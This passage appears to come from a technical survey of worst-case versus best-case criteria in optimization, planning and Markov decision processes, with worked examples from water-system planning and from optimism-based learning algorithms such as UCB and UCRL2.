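The dual problem is to find the lowest y that satisfies both conditions. The merchant's best case is a = 3, where the conditions become y ≥ 4 and y ≥ 5. The merchant then pays 5 per hour, or 300 in total, which equals the manufacturer's guarantee. If the merchant had to satisfy the conditions for every possible a, the price would be 6 per hour and the total 360, which equals the manufacturer's best case, where each unit of the first product takes 2 hours.

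According to Beck and Ben-Tal, the first match occurs because a pessimistic manufacturer underestimates what the resources are worth, so the merchant can offer less. They prove that the match holds for linear programs whenever the uncertainty is separate for each constraint and the worst-case problem meets a standard regularity condition.

For convex problems in general, the dual of the worst-case problem and the best case of the dual differ only in the order of the last two steps. In the first, the prices are set, then the decision maker picks x, then an adversary picks the data. In the second, the data are picked before x. By the minimax theorem, the order makes no difference if the cost is convex in x and concave in the unknown data. Otherwise, the best case of the dual gives only a lower bound on the worst-case cost. In a data-fitting example with A between 1 and 3 and b = −2, the smallest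 worst-case misfit is 1, but the best case of the dual is 0.

The theorem also helps with computation. The merchant's best-case problem is nonlinear as written because it multiplies two unknowns, a and y. Replacing a × y with a single variable v makes it linear, since v can be anything from 2y to 3y and the condition a × y ≥ 12 becomes v ≥ 12. This substitution requires y to be non-negative. *A Unified Theory of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) extends the principle to nonlinear problems and to sets of probability distributions, and gives conditions under which both problems have finite convex versions that a computer can solve.

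### Strong plans and weak plans

In a sequence of actions, each action may have several possible outcomes, and later actions can depend on which outcomes occurred. Researchers in automated planning often leave out probabilities and consider only which outcomes are possible. A *strong plan* reaches the goal whatever the outcomes are, and a *weak plan* reaches it under some outcomes. If every complete list of outcomes counts as a model, a strong plan succeeds under every model and a weak plan under at least one.

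Suppose a courier in a lobby has to reach an office. The lift goes straight there if it works, but if it jams, the courier is stuck. The stairs always lead to a corridor, where a door always leads to the office. Taking the stairs and then the door is a strong plan, while taking the lift is only a weak one.

An algorithm can find both kinds of plan by working backwards from the goal. It starts with a set that contains only the office. To find strong plans, it adds every place where some action has all its outcomes in the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. It adds the corridor in the first round and the lobby in the second, because of the stairs. To find weak plans, it needs only one of an action's outcomes to be in the set, so it adds the lobby in the first round, because of the lift. It never adds the jammed lift to either set.

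Replacing each uncertain action with several certain ones, such as "take the lift and it works" and "take the lift and it jams", lets any ordinary route finder solve the problem, but it treats the outcomes as if the courier could choose them. The route finder will choose the lift, which takes one action, over the stairs, which take two. The error grows with the length of the plan. A ten-step plan that needs every step to work, each with probability 1/2, succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, but the route finder would still choose it over a reliable plan with eleven steps.

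*Strong cyclic* plans are a compromise: they may repeat steps, but they never lead to a state from which the goal can't be reached. If a jammed lift always returned to the lobby, riding it until it worked would be a strong cyclic plan. It would not be a strong plan, because the lift could jam every time.

### Worst and best values in every state

When some information about probabilities is available, an agent can calculate how much each state is worth. In an *interval Markov decision process*, each transition probability lies in a known interval. A reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t of its face value, where the discount factor γ is below 1, and the value of a state is the expected total of these discounted rewards. Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, state the equations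 for the highest worst-case value V↓ and the highest best-case value V↑:

V↓(s) = max over a of [ r↓(s, a) + γ × min over p of Σ p(s′) V↓(s′) ]

V↑(s) = max over a of [ r↑(s, a) + γ × max over p of Σ p(s′) V↑(s′) ]

Here r↓ and r↑ are the lowest and highest plausible rewards, and p can be any distribution over the next states s′ that fits the intervals. The two equations are called the robust and optimistic Bellman equations, after Richard Bellman, who developed the method for known models. The agent maximises in both, but they differ in how p is chosen.

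Finding the worst p mainly requires sorting the states by value. Suppose an action can lead to states worth 0, 10 and 20, with probabilities in the intervals [0.1, 0.5], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.2, 0.6], respectively.

1. Give every state its lowest probability: 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. This leaves 0.5 to hand out.
2. Give as much as possible to the worst state. It can take 0.4 more, which brings it to 0.5.
3. Give the remaining 0.1 to the next worst state, which brings it to 0.3.

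The worst distribution is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with an expected value of 7. Starting from the best state instead gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with an expected value of 15.

For example, let γ be 0.9 and suppose an agent can stay or leap. Staying earns 1 per step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 if the agent stays forever. Leaping earns nothing immediately, but leads to a state worth 20 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and otherwise to a state worth 0. Leaping is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.6 in the worst case and 0.9 × 0.6 × 20 = 10.8 in the best case. An agent using the robust equation would stay, and one using the optimistic equation would leap. If the agent knew the probability, it should leap when that probability was above 5/9.

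In larger problems, where each state's value depends on the others, the agent starts with a guess and applies the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Starting from 0, the estimated robust value of the example's first state rises to 3.6, 4.24, 4.82 and so on towards 10. The leap has the higher value in the first round because the rewards from staying have not yet added up.

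The two equations lead to different choices about the leap partly because the agent cannot try again after a failed leap. If failure returned the agent to the start, repeated leaps would be worth 12.86 even if each one succeeded with probability 0.2. Leaping would then be the better choice under the robust equation too.

### When the uncertainty in each state is independent

Both equations pick a distribution separately for each state-action pair. This gives the right answer only if the plausible set is *rectangular*, which here means that it contains every combination of the distributions plausible for each pair. Otherwise, the equations may combine effects that cannot occur together, as the point-based rule did with the proton beam.

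The worst case of a policy is easy to find when the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the transition probabilities in each state can be chosen independently of those in other states. Grand-Clément describes an adversary who chooses these probabilities to make the agent's return as low as possible. With a rectangular set, the adversary can combine any allowed choice in one state with any in another, just as the agent can with actions. Finding the worst model is then an ordinary decision problem, which the algorithms that find the best policy can also solve.

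Without this freedom, finding the worst case is NP-hard even for one fixed policy. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from one by Joel Goh and coauthors, uses the problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every place exactly once. The agent moves along the links at random, makes no choices, and earns 1 each time it is at home. The plausible models include all transition probabilities for which the probabilities of moves out of each place add up to 1, and so do the probabilities of moves into it. Because of the second condition, the probabilities at different places can't be chosen independently.

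The worst model keeps the agent away from home for as long as possible. It can make every trip a full tour of the network exactly when the puzzle has a solution. With five places and γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is 1/(1 − 0.9⁵), or about 2.44, if such a tour exists, and higher if not. A fast way to compute worst cases would therefore solve the puzzle quickly too. If each visit home gives a reward of −1 instead of 1, the same argument shows that best cases are equally hard to compute.

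With a short list of models, the best case is again easy to compute, because the agent can solve one ordinary Markov decision process for each model. But Grand-Clément reports that finding the policy with the highest worst-case return is NP-hard in general, even for two models, if their transition probabilities differ.

A modeller could make the set rectangular by adding all the missing combinations, but this can remove the benefit of learning. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and both states lead back to the start. Two models disagree about which action leads to the good state. At γ = 0.9, reaching the good state every time is worth 4.74.

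If one model is true throughout, the agent can toss a coin the first time, see where its action leads, and choose correctly from then on. This guarantees an expected 4.29. If an adversary can switch models before every choice, past observations don't help, so the agent can do no better than toss a coin each time, which guarantees an expected 2.37. If the adversary can choose the model after seeing the action, it can send the agent to the bad state every time, and the guarantee is 0. The best case is 4.74 in all three situations.

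A robust Bellman equation that treats each action separately gives the last answer, 0. That answer would be a poor guide for an agent who knows the rules are fixed, just as the enlarged set was for the agent who knew the coin was fair.

### Treating each model as an objective

Botte and Schöbel's test, which treats each objective under each model as a separate objective, also works for policies. Grand-Clément collects a policy's returns under the different models into a vector and compares these vectors by dominance. In one example with a discount factor of 1/2, action 1 ends the process with a payoff of 1 under the first model, and action 2 ends it with a payoff of 4 under the second. Otherwise, the actions have no effect.

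| Policy | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 1 once, then action 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Action 2 once, then action 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 4 |

No policy can get more than 1 under the first model, so no policy can guarantee more than 1. Trying action 1 and then switching to action 2 guarantees 1. Wasting a turn before the switch also guarantees 1, but it lowers the return under the second model from 2 to 1. The policy that wastes a turn is therefore optimal in the worst case, even though the one that doesn't dominates it.

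Grand-Clément proves that no policy is better than a worst-case optimal one under every model, and that at least one worst-case optimal policy is efficient. The proof of the second claim requires the set of possible return vectors to be compact. An agent can find an efficient policy by choosing, among all the worst-case optimal policies, one with the highest total return across the models. The best-case criterion needs a similar tie-break. In the example, always using action 2 achieves the highest return, 4, but trying action 2 once and then switching is better under the first model and just as good under the second.

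Both criteria also leave out efficient policies that lie between the extremes. For example, tossing a coin at the start to choose between the two switching policies is efficient, with expected returns of 0.75 and 3, but it gives neither the best guarantee nor the best prospect.

Maximising a weighted sum of the returns can find policies of this kind. If the models differ only in their rewards, this is easy, because the weighted sum is the return in a single process with averaged rewards. If they also differ in their transition probabilities, the problem is NP-hard in general, even with two models and equal weights. With two models, then, the best case can be much easier to compute than the worst case or the average.

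### Trading the worst case against the expected one

A decision maker may have a best estimate of the model and want to do well if it is right without doing terribly if it is wrong. *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2006) gives each policy two scores, its return under the estimated parameters and its worst-case return. When only the rewards are uncertain, the paper's algorithm computes every efficient trade-off in one run. It maximises a weighted sum of the two scores and follows the solution as the weight moves from one score to the other. The solution needs to change only at a finite number of weights, so the algorithm can jump from one of these weights to the next.

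Xu and Mannor tested the method on a machine that wears out. At each stage, the operator can replace it at a known cost or keep running it at a cost that becomes less certain as wear increases. The policy with the lowest estimated total cost has an estimated total of about 16.8 and a worst-case total of about 29.3. The most robust policy has totals of about 18.8 and 25.7, so its estimated cost is about 12 per cent higher and its worst-case cost about 12 per cent lower. Other policies offer compromises between these two. Xu and Mannor also simulated each policy with 300 random draws of the costs. Policies near the estimated optimum had the lowest average cost, but more robust ones did better on measures that heavily penalised very expensive runs.

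When transition probabilities are uncertain, the right action in a state may depend on how the agent got there. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, an agent in one state can choose a sure 5 or a gamble that yields 8 under the estimated model and 4 in the worst case. Two routes can lead to this state, but under the estimated model the first never does and yields 10 instead.

Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the estimate and the worst case. If it arrived by the second route, the sure option scores 5 + 5 and the gamble scores 8 + 4, so it should gamble. If it arrived by the first route, its choice cannot affect the score under the estimate, because the estimate gives that route zero probability. Only the worst case matters then, so it should take the sure option, which scores 5 rather than 4. Arriving by the first route is evidence that the estimate was wrong, so it seems reasonable for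 the agent to be more careful. But a policy that depends on the whole history is much harder to compute.

Scheftelowitsch and colleagues add the best case as a third score. Each policy gets a worst value, an "average" value and a best value, where the "average" is the policy's value in a process where every uncertain parameter equals its expected value. If a leap succeeds with probability 0.4 on average, staying scores (10, 10, 10) and leaping scores (3.6, 7.2, 10.8). Neither policy dominates the other, so a decision maker would see both.

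The exact algorithm starts with any policy, changes the action in one state at a time, and discards the change if the old policy dominates the new one. After as many rounds as there are states, it has found every efficient policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The *Online Companion for "Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes"* (2017) contains the proof. If every one-state change from a policy towards a different, efficient policy made things worse, the first policy would be at least as good as any mixture of the two, including the efficient policy itself, which is a contradiction.

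The list of efficient policies can be exponentially long, so the same researchers designed a faster method. It starts from three policies, each the best on one score, and drops a policy as soon as it finds another that dominates it. They compared it with SPEA2, a general-purpose evolutionary algorithm, on a model of a server farm that can switch servers off to save energy. Each SPEA2 run lasted 1,000 seconds, while the new method never took more than 330. In nearly all cases, the new method found a policy at least as good as each one that SPEA2 found. SPEA2 never found a strictly better policy, and it matched the new method only on problems with at most 20 states.

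The new method is not guaranteed to find the whole front. It gave the same result as the exact algorithm on the server problem with three servers and room for two customers, which has only 30 states. On randomly generated grids with up to 400 states, it took less than a second on average per policy found. It slowed down on the larger versions of a model of visitors walking through a museum because they had so many efficient policies.

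### Several rewards and interval probabilities together

An agent may also have several objectives within each model, as when a robot must cross a room safely and quickly. In *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues (2017) ask whether a single policy can meet a target on every objective under all plausible transition probabilities.

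In one small process, action a earns 3 and reaches a state t with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Action b earns 1 and reaches t with a probability between 2/5 and 3/5. Suppose the agent needs an expected reward of at least 2 and a probability of at least 0.35 of reaching t. Neither action meets both targets, because a guarantees a probability of only about 0.33 and b earns only 1. Choosing between them with a fair coin meets both, with an expected reward of 2 and a probability of at least about 0.37 of reaching t. So does any policy that chooses a between 50 and 75 per cent of the time.

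This example is easy because it ends after one step. Hahn and colleagues prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a very long time. One could translate it into a game between the agent and an adversary, but the translation adds an exponential amount of computation. Their algorithm instead approximates the set of achievable targets by repeatedly updating state values. The journal version, *Interval Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives* (Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019), also generates an approximate trade-off curve and applies a prototype to several case studies.

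## How much the criteria disagree on real planning problems

Choosing between the worst-case and best-case criteria matters only if they lead to different plans. In the four-action example they do. On the first objective, maximin ranks the actions A, C, D, B and maximax ranks them B, C, A, D, so the two rules agree on only two of the six pairs. But that example is invented, and it could have been built to show any amount of disagreement. Water planners, who have to commit to reservoirs and pipelines without knowing the future climate, have counted agreeing pairs in the same way using computer models of actual rivers and lakes.

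### Ten rules and three water systems

The operator of Lake Como, in northern Italy, controls how much water leaves the lake. Keeping the lake full in early summer supplies the farms downstream but raises the risk of floods in the city of Como. In 2016, Matteo Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti took 19 release policies that were efficient under the historical climate and simulated each in 28 climate scenarios. They compared maximin, maximax, the Hurwicz rule, minimax regret and equal weights, and found that the lake's performance varied considerably with the rule. Analysts who assumed the wrong rule for the operator generally underestimated how well the lake would perform.

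McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, extended the comparison to ten rules and two more systems:

| System | Plans | Scenarios | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Adelaide, Australia | 72 schedules for building desalination plants, rainwater tanks and stormwater schemes | 125 | Share of years in which supply meets demand |
| Lake Como, Italy | 19 release policies | 28 | Share of days without flooding; share of irrigation demand met |
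| Waas, an invented river based on the Dutch Waal | 11 flood protection plans | 3,000 | Flood damage; casualties |

They ranked the plans on one objective at a time. For each two rules, they then counted the pairs of plans that both rules put in the same order. These are the percentages for four of the rules:

| Rules compared | Adelaide supply | Como flooding | Como irrigation | Waas damage | Waas casualties |
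|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and maximax | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Maximin and equal weights | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Maximax and minimax regret | 92 | 50 | 78 | 96 | 71 |
| Maximax and equal weights | 88 | 53 | 77 | 96 | 82 |
| Minimax regret and equal weights | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |

Maximin and maximax agree on no more pairs in Adelaide or on flooding at Lake Como than two unrelated rankings without ties would, which is about half. On flood damage in the Waas, they disagree on only 3 of the 55 pairs.

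Some of the low agreement in Adelaide comes from ties rather than opposite rankings. Many of the Adelaide plans never meet demand in their worst scenario, so maximin ties them at zero, and a tie under one rule counts as a disagreement when the other rule ranks the plans strictly. On flooding at Lake Como, maximax disagrees with the other rules, perhaps because many policies prevent nearly all floods in the mildest scenario. The Hurwicz rule agrees with maximax on 98 per cent of pairs in Adelaide and with maximin on all pairs for flooding at Lake Como, as we would expect if the Adelaide plans differ mainly in their best scenario and the Lake Como policies mainly in their worst.

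Minimax regret and equal weights agree on at least 89 per cent of pairs in every column, even though they violate different axioms on Milnor's list. For these plans, choosing between them matters much less than choosing between the worst-case and best-case criteria.

The largest disagreements involve rules that score how steady a plan is. One such rule adds up how far a plan falls below its own median in the worse half of the scenarios. At Lake Como, with the same policies and scenarios, this rule agrees with minimax regret on 97 per cent of pairs for flooding but only 6 per cent for irrigation. McPhail and colleagues link this to drier summers affecting some policies more than others. A policy that normally delivers plenty of water has further to fall in a dry scenario, so the rule can favour a policy that delivers little in every scenario.

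McPhail and colleagues expect two rules to agree when they process the results in similar ways and when the same plan does better in most scenarios. They add that if one plan is better in every scenario, all rules must rank it higher. That is true of the four rules in the table but not of rules that penalise variation. With a large enough penalty, such a rule ranks a plan worth 5 in each of two scenarios above one worth 6 in the first and 10 in the second, because the worse plan varies less.

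Two rules can agree on almost every pair of plans and still recommend different ones. If they rank 11 plans identically except for swapping the top two, they agree on 54 of the 55 pairs. Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, compared two regret rules with two rules that check whether a plan meets set requirements. They found that the choice of rule could significantly change the selected plan, although the two regret rules tended to agree. Drouet, Bosetti and Tavoni (2015), in *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report of the IPCC*, compared maximin, expected utility and maximin expected utility for choosing a limit on total carbon emissions, and also found that the rule had a large effect on the choice.

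With several objectives, the decision maker's priorities also matter. *How should diverse stakeholder interests shape evaluations* examines a proposed transfer of water between river basins in southern India. The ranking of the strategies changed significantly with the priorities of the parties involved and their attitude to risk.

### What worst-case protection costs

A planner who works from a best estimate may want to know how much worst-case protection costs if the estimate is right. Schöbel and Zhou-Kangas (2021), in *The price of multiobjective robustness*, define this cost for several objectives. Let m₀ be the reference model, and call an action robust if it is point-based robust efficient. Then

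price(x) = min over robust y of ( max over objectives i of |fᵢ(x, m₀) − fᵢ(y, m₀)| ).

The measure is the largest change in any one objective, under the reference model, when the agent switches from x to the nearest robust action.

With m1 as the reference model, B gives (9,8). The only robust action, A, gives (5,5), so choosing A over B loses at most 4 on either objective. In return, the agent's worst vector improves from (2,3) to (5,5).

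Schöbel and Zhou-Kangas prove that, starting from an action that is efficient under the reference model, light robustness can select a fully robust action exactly when the tolerance is at least the price. This is why A became available in the earlier example once the tolerance reached 4 on both objectives. They also show that, because B is at least as good as A under the reference model, the price of B cannot exceed A's largest regret on any objective, which is also 4.

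However, the formula measures distance, not direction. Under m1, moving from D to A changes the outcome from (4,4) to (5,5), so D has a price of 1 even though the move improves both objectives. The price also depends on the units, so Schöbel and Zhou-Kangas recommend putting the objectives on a common scale first.

The price varies a great deal, even within one of the small problems constructed to illustrate it. In one example, an action consists of two numbers between −2 and 2. The actions (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both efficient under the reference model, but only (2, 2) is also robust. Its price is 0, while the price of (2, −2) is 2. Such examples do not show how large the price usually is. The 12 per cent rise in estimated cost for Xu and Mannor's machine gives a better idea of the possible size, but it is only one case.

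The choice of criterion can depend on how other people will judge the result. Groetzner and Werner (2022), in *Multiobjective optimization under uncertainty*, point out that investment managers have to compete with the best of their rivals. For these managers, a small regret can matter more than a good worst case.

### One seller, three kinds of worst case

A seller may care about the worst case and about regret without wanting to choose between them. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, study a seller with one product and one buyer. The buyer's value, the most the buyer would pay, comes from a distribution that the seller knows only in part. The seller may pick the price at random and can judge a pricing rule by

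- its lowest expected revenue;
- its largest regret, compared with a seller who knew the distribution;
- its lowest ratio of expected revenue to what that better-informed seller would earn.

Suppose the seller knows only that the value lies between 2 and 10. Always charging 2 guarantees a revenue of 2, but the regret is 8 if the value is 10. The seller minimises the largest regret by drawing the price from between 10/e (about 3.68) and 10, with probability density 1/p at price p. A buyer whose value v is in that range pays v − 3.68 on average, so the regret is 3.68 for every such v. But a buyer with a value of 3 never buys, so the guaranteed revenue under this rule is zero.

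| Pricing rule | Lowest revenue | Largest regret | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for revenue | 2 | 8 | 0.20 |
| Best for regret | 0 | 3.68 | 0 |
| Best for the ratio | 0.77 | 6.17 | 0.38 |
| Compromise | 1.27 | 5.78 | 0.24 |

The compromise charges 2 about 64 per cent of the time and otherwise draws a price between about 5.2 and 10, usually near the top of that range. It achieves about 64 per cent of the best possible result on each criterion. (For regret, where smaller is better, this is the lowest possible regret, 3.68, divided by the compromise's regret, 5.78.) Each of the other three rules falls below 50 per cent on at least one criterion.

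Anunrojwong and colleagues find the same pattern when the seller has more information. If the seller knows the mean value and an upper bound, the rule that is best for revenue can fall to 58 per cent of the best possible result on regret. The rule that is best for regret can fall to 45 per cent on revenue, and the rule that is best for the ratio can fall to 68 per cent on revenue. Yet for every mean they tested, some pricing rule achieves at least 92 per cent on each of the three criteria. The corresponding figure is 86 per cent when the seller also knows the variance, 61 per cent when the seller knows the median instead of the mean, and 58 per cent when the seller knows only a lower and an upper bound.

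When several rules tied for best on one criterion, Anunrojwong and colleagues used the one that did best on the other criterion they were testing, so the poor results are not due to an unlucky choice among tied rules. They found the compromise by searching for the highest percentage that a single rule could reach on all three criteria, using a linear program to check each percentage.

The compromise does well on all three criteria, but they are all worst-case criteria. A seller guided by the best case would charge 10, earning 10 from a buyer who values the product at 10 and nothing from anyone else. The compromise earns only about 4.2 on average from that buyer, less than half of the best case.

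### Optimism when the data are limited

Optimism can also help in a single decision based on a small sample. The usual method is to choose the action with the highest average over the sample. Jun-ya Gotoh, Michael Kim and Andrew Lim compared it with methods that first shift the sample's distribution slightly for the worse or for the better. They showed that one of these shifts can beat the usual method's average performance on new data, but which one depends on the problem.

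Suppose a firm that makes x units earns sx − x³/3, where s is the average revenue per unit. The best output is √s. The true s is 5, but the firm's sample gives an estimate of 1 or 9, each with probability one half. If the firm trusts the estimate, it makes 1 or 3 units and earns 4.67 or 6, an average of 5.33. Adding 1 to the estimate raises the average to 5.70, and subtracting 1 lowers it to 3.30. Optimism helps because output responds more strongly to the estimate when the estimate is low, so the firm gains more from raising an underestimate than it loses from raising an overestimate. If output responded more strongly to high estimates, a small shift towards caution would help instead.

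The optimistic firm is also more exposed to error. If the true s drops by 1, the firm's profit falls by 1 for each unit it makes, and it makes more units whichever estimate it gets. Gotoh, Kim and Lim found more generally that optimistic decisions are more sensitive to model error. They also warned that the right size of shift is hard to find when data are scarce, which is when a correction would be most useful.

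### Which scenarios to include

The worst and best cases in all these comparisons depend on which scenarios are included. Adding one extreme scenario, such as a severe drought in Adelaide, can lower every plan's worst value without changing the average much.

*Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) compares scores for the same plans under different sets of scenarios. It uses the Lake Problem, a standard test case in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. The natural inflow of pollution, the rates at which the lake removes and recycles it, and the discount rate are all uncertain. Changing the scenarios changed the scores a lot but the order of the plans relatively little. A planner could therefore put more trust in a claim that one plan is more robust than another than in a claim that a plan will meet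 its target in 90 per cent of futures.

Rankings can also change when the range of scenarios is widened enough. McPhail and colleagues cite an airport study in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, and worse when they covered a wide range. Results also depend on which plans are compared. Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared three ways of searching for candidate plans on the Lake Problem and found more robust solutions when the search took more account of robustness. Comparing criteria on a shortlist can't show which plans a wider search using each criterion would have found.

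Most of these studies also leave out learning. A Lake Como policy sets each day's release from the date, the lake's level and the previous day's inflow, so it responds to the weather but does not use past inflows to work out which climate scenario is true. Giuliani and Castelletti did let the operator's attitude change after good or bad experiences, and this could strongly affect the results. But an operator who becomes more cautious after a flood has not necessarily learned anything about the climate. In these comparisons, a plan that maximax favours gets credit only for the water it delivers or the floods it prevents, not for what the operator could learn by trying it.

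## Why acting on the best plausible model leads to learning

An agent that will face the same choice again can use the result to choose better next time. Suppose the four-action example runs for ten rounds and the same model is true in every round. After each round, the agent sees the values of both objectives. It chooses by the first objective and uses the second to break ties.

A robust agent plays A because A has the highest worst-case value, 5, on the first objective. A gives (5,5) under every model, so the result rules out none of them and the agent plays A again. After ten rounds its total is (50,50) and the same three models are still plausible.

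An existential agent starts with B because B gives 9 under m1. B's outcome differs under each model, so one trial reveals which model is true. From then on, the agent plays B if the true model is m1, A if it is m2 and C if it is m3. Under m3, C ties with A on the first objective and beats it on the second.

| True model | A every time | B once, then the best action |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | (50,50) | (90,80) |
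| m2 | (50,50) | (47,48) |
| m3 | (50,50) | (49,58) |

On the first objective, trying B gains 40 under m1 and loses 3 or 1 otherwise. More rounds would increase the gain but not the losses. If m1 has probability p and m2 is the only alternative, trying B gives a higher expected total when 40p exceeds 3(1 − p), or when p is above about 0.07. In a single round, p would have to be above 3/7.

The robust agent still plays A throughout when it applies maximin to whole ten-round plans, because that guarantees 50 on the first objective, while trying B guarantees only 47. An agent that minimises its largest total regret would try B, because that regret is 3 for trying B and 40 for playing A throughout.

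### Why a disappointed optimist learns something

The same reasoning works for any finite list of models if outcomes contain no chance. Take one objective, and let U(a) be the best value of action a under any plausible model. The optimist picks the action with the highest U(a). Because the true model is plausible, this U(a) is at least as high as the best value anyone could get under the true model. Then one of two things happens:

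- The action gives U(a), so no other action would have done better.
- The action gives less than U(a), so every model under which it gives U(a) is false, and the agent can discard those models.

Each disappointment removes at least one model and never removes the true one, so with N models the optimist has at most N − 1 disappointing rounds, however long the game lasts. Its *cumulative regret*, the total shortfall against the best fixed policy, eventually stops growing.

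By contrast, a pessimist that underestimates an action it has never tried avoids that action, so it never sees the evidence that would correct the estimate. Under m1, the robust agent gives up 4 on the first objective in every round and sees nothing in its results to indicate a mistake.

### Upper confidence bounds

When rewards are partly random, one bad result no longer refutes a model. The standard setting is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. Each action has an unknown average reward, and the agent sees only the reward of the action it takes. In *The End of Optimism?*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) trace the use of optimism in bandit problems to 1995 papers by Rajeev Agrawal and by Michael Katehakis and Herbert Robbins, and to later work by Peter Auer and others.

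Suppose there are k actions and T rounds. Each action's average reward lies between 0 and 1, and single rewards vary around it no more widely than a standard normal distribution. The *upper-confidence-bound rule* tries every action once, then always picks the action with the highest

observed average + β/√n, where β = √(2 log(2kT/δ)).

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried that action, and δ is a small probability of failure that the agent accepts. We can bound the regret in five steps.

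1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed average after n tries is more than β/√n away from the true average with probability at most δ/(kT). There are k actions and at most T possible values of n. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every true average stays within β/√n of its observed average throughout. These intervals define the plausible set.
2. The upper end of the best action's interval is at least as high as its true average, μ*. The agent picked the action with the highest upper end, so that upper end is also at least μ*.
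3. The chosen action's interval has width 2β/√n and contains its true average. That average is therefore at least μ* − 2β/√n, and the expected shortfall in the round is at most 2β/√n.
4. If the agent tries an action N times in all, its shortfalls after the first try add up to at most 2β(1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + …), which is below 4β√N. The first try costs at most 1.
5. The numbers of tries add up to T, and the sum of their square roots is largest when they are all equal, which gives √(kT). The cumulative regret is therefore at most k + 4β√(kT).

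This total grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round tends to zero. Step 3 is the noisy version of the earlier argument. A large shortfall is possible only if the chosen action's interval is wide, and choosing the action narrows it.

Step 3 also limits how often the agent can choose a particular bad action. If an action's average is Δ below the best, the rule cannot choose it after 2β/√n falls below Δ, so the agent tries it at most 1 + 8 log(2kT/δ)/Δ² times. With two actions, Δ = 0.5, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the agent tries the worse action at most 487 times. In the long run, a well-tuned version of the rule has a regret of about 2 log(T)/Δ for each inferior action. For normally distributed rewards, this matches a lower limit that Tze Leung Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 for any rule that learns well on every bandit problem.

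### Optimism in a Markov decision process

In a Markov decision process, the agent may need several steps to reach the state where it can test something. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-MAX*, handle this by starting with the most optimistic model, in which every action in every state gives the maximum reward. The agent follows the best policy for this model. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the assumed values for that action with what it observed. The policy therefore leads towards unfamiliar actions unless the familiar part of the process already gives nearly as much reward, and the agent needs no separate rule for when to explore. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that it reaches near-optimal average reward in polynomial time.

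R-max treats an action as either unknown or known. UCRL2, from Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, uses partial knowledge as well:

1. From the data so far, the agent estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities for each action in each state, and puts a confidence region around each estimate. The plausible set contains every process that fits these regions.
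2. It finds the process and policy with the highest average reward in this set. It does this by treating the choice of process as part of the choice of action, much as in the optimistic Bellman equation.
3. It follows that policy until it has used some action in some state as often as in all earlier episodes together. Then it updates its estimates and plans again.

With S states, A actions per state and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

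34 × D × S × √(A × T × log(T/δ)).

D is the *diameter* of the process. For each pair of states, the fastest policy for getting from one to the other has an average travel time, and the diameter is the longest of these times. It matters because an experiment can take the agent to a bad part of the process, and getting back may take up to D steps on average. If there is no way back, the diameter is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, so irreversible harm needs a different treatment.

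Jaksch and colleagues also prove that, if S, A, D and T are large enough, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) on some process. UCRL2's bound therefore grows with T at nearly the best possible rate. They calculate that the guarantees for R-max imply regret that grows at best like T^(2/3), compared with roughly T^(1/2) for UCRL2.

The constants in the bound are too large for it to be much use in planning. With 10 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 20, the formula of Jaksch and colleagues gives about 2.9 trillion steps for 90 per cent confidence that the average regret is below 0.1 per step. The algorithm may do well much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

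The proof also assumes that the true process stays the same, since old data could otherwise rule out the current process. For a process that changes a known number of times, Jaksch and colleagues restart the algorithm at set intervals and discard what it has learned. Regret then grows like T^(2/3).

### What optimism overlooks

An optimist chooses experiments for their possible reward, so it may miss others that sacrifice less reward. In the ten-round game, one trial of C would also reveal the true model. Starting with C gives (49,51) under m2 and (50,60) under m3, which is better than starting with B, although it gives only (87,76) under m1. Even D, which A dominates under every model, reveals the model to an agent that sees both objectives, but an optimist never tries D because it cannot be the best action.

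This is harmless here because B is just as informative. Lattimore and Szepesvári found a case where it is very costly. Rewards depend on two unknown numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, and there are three actions:

- *main* pays θ₁ on average;
- *probe* pays θ₂;
- *rival* pays (1 − ε)θ₁ + cεθ₂, where ε is tiny and c is a constant above 1.

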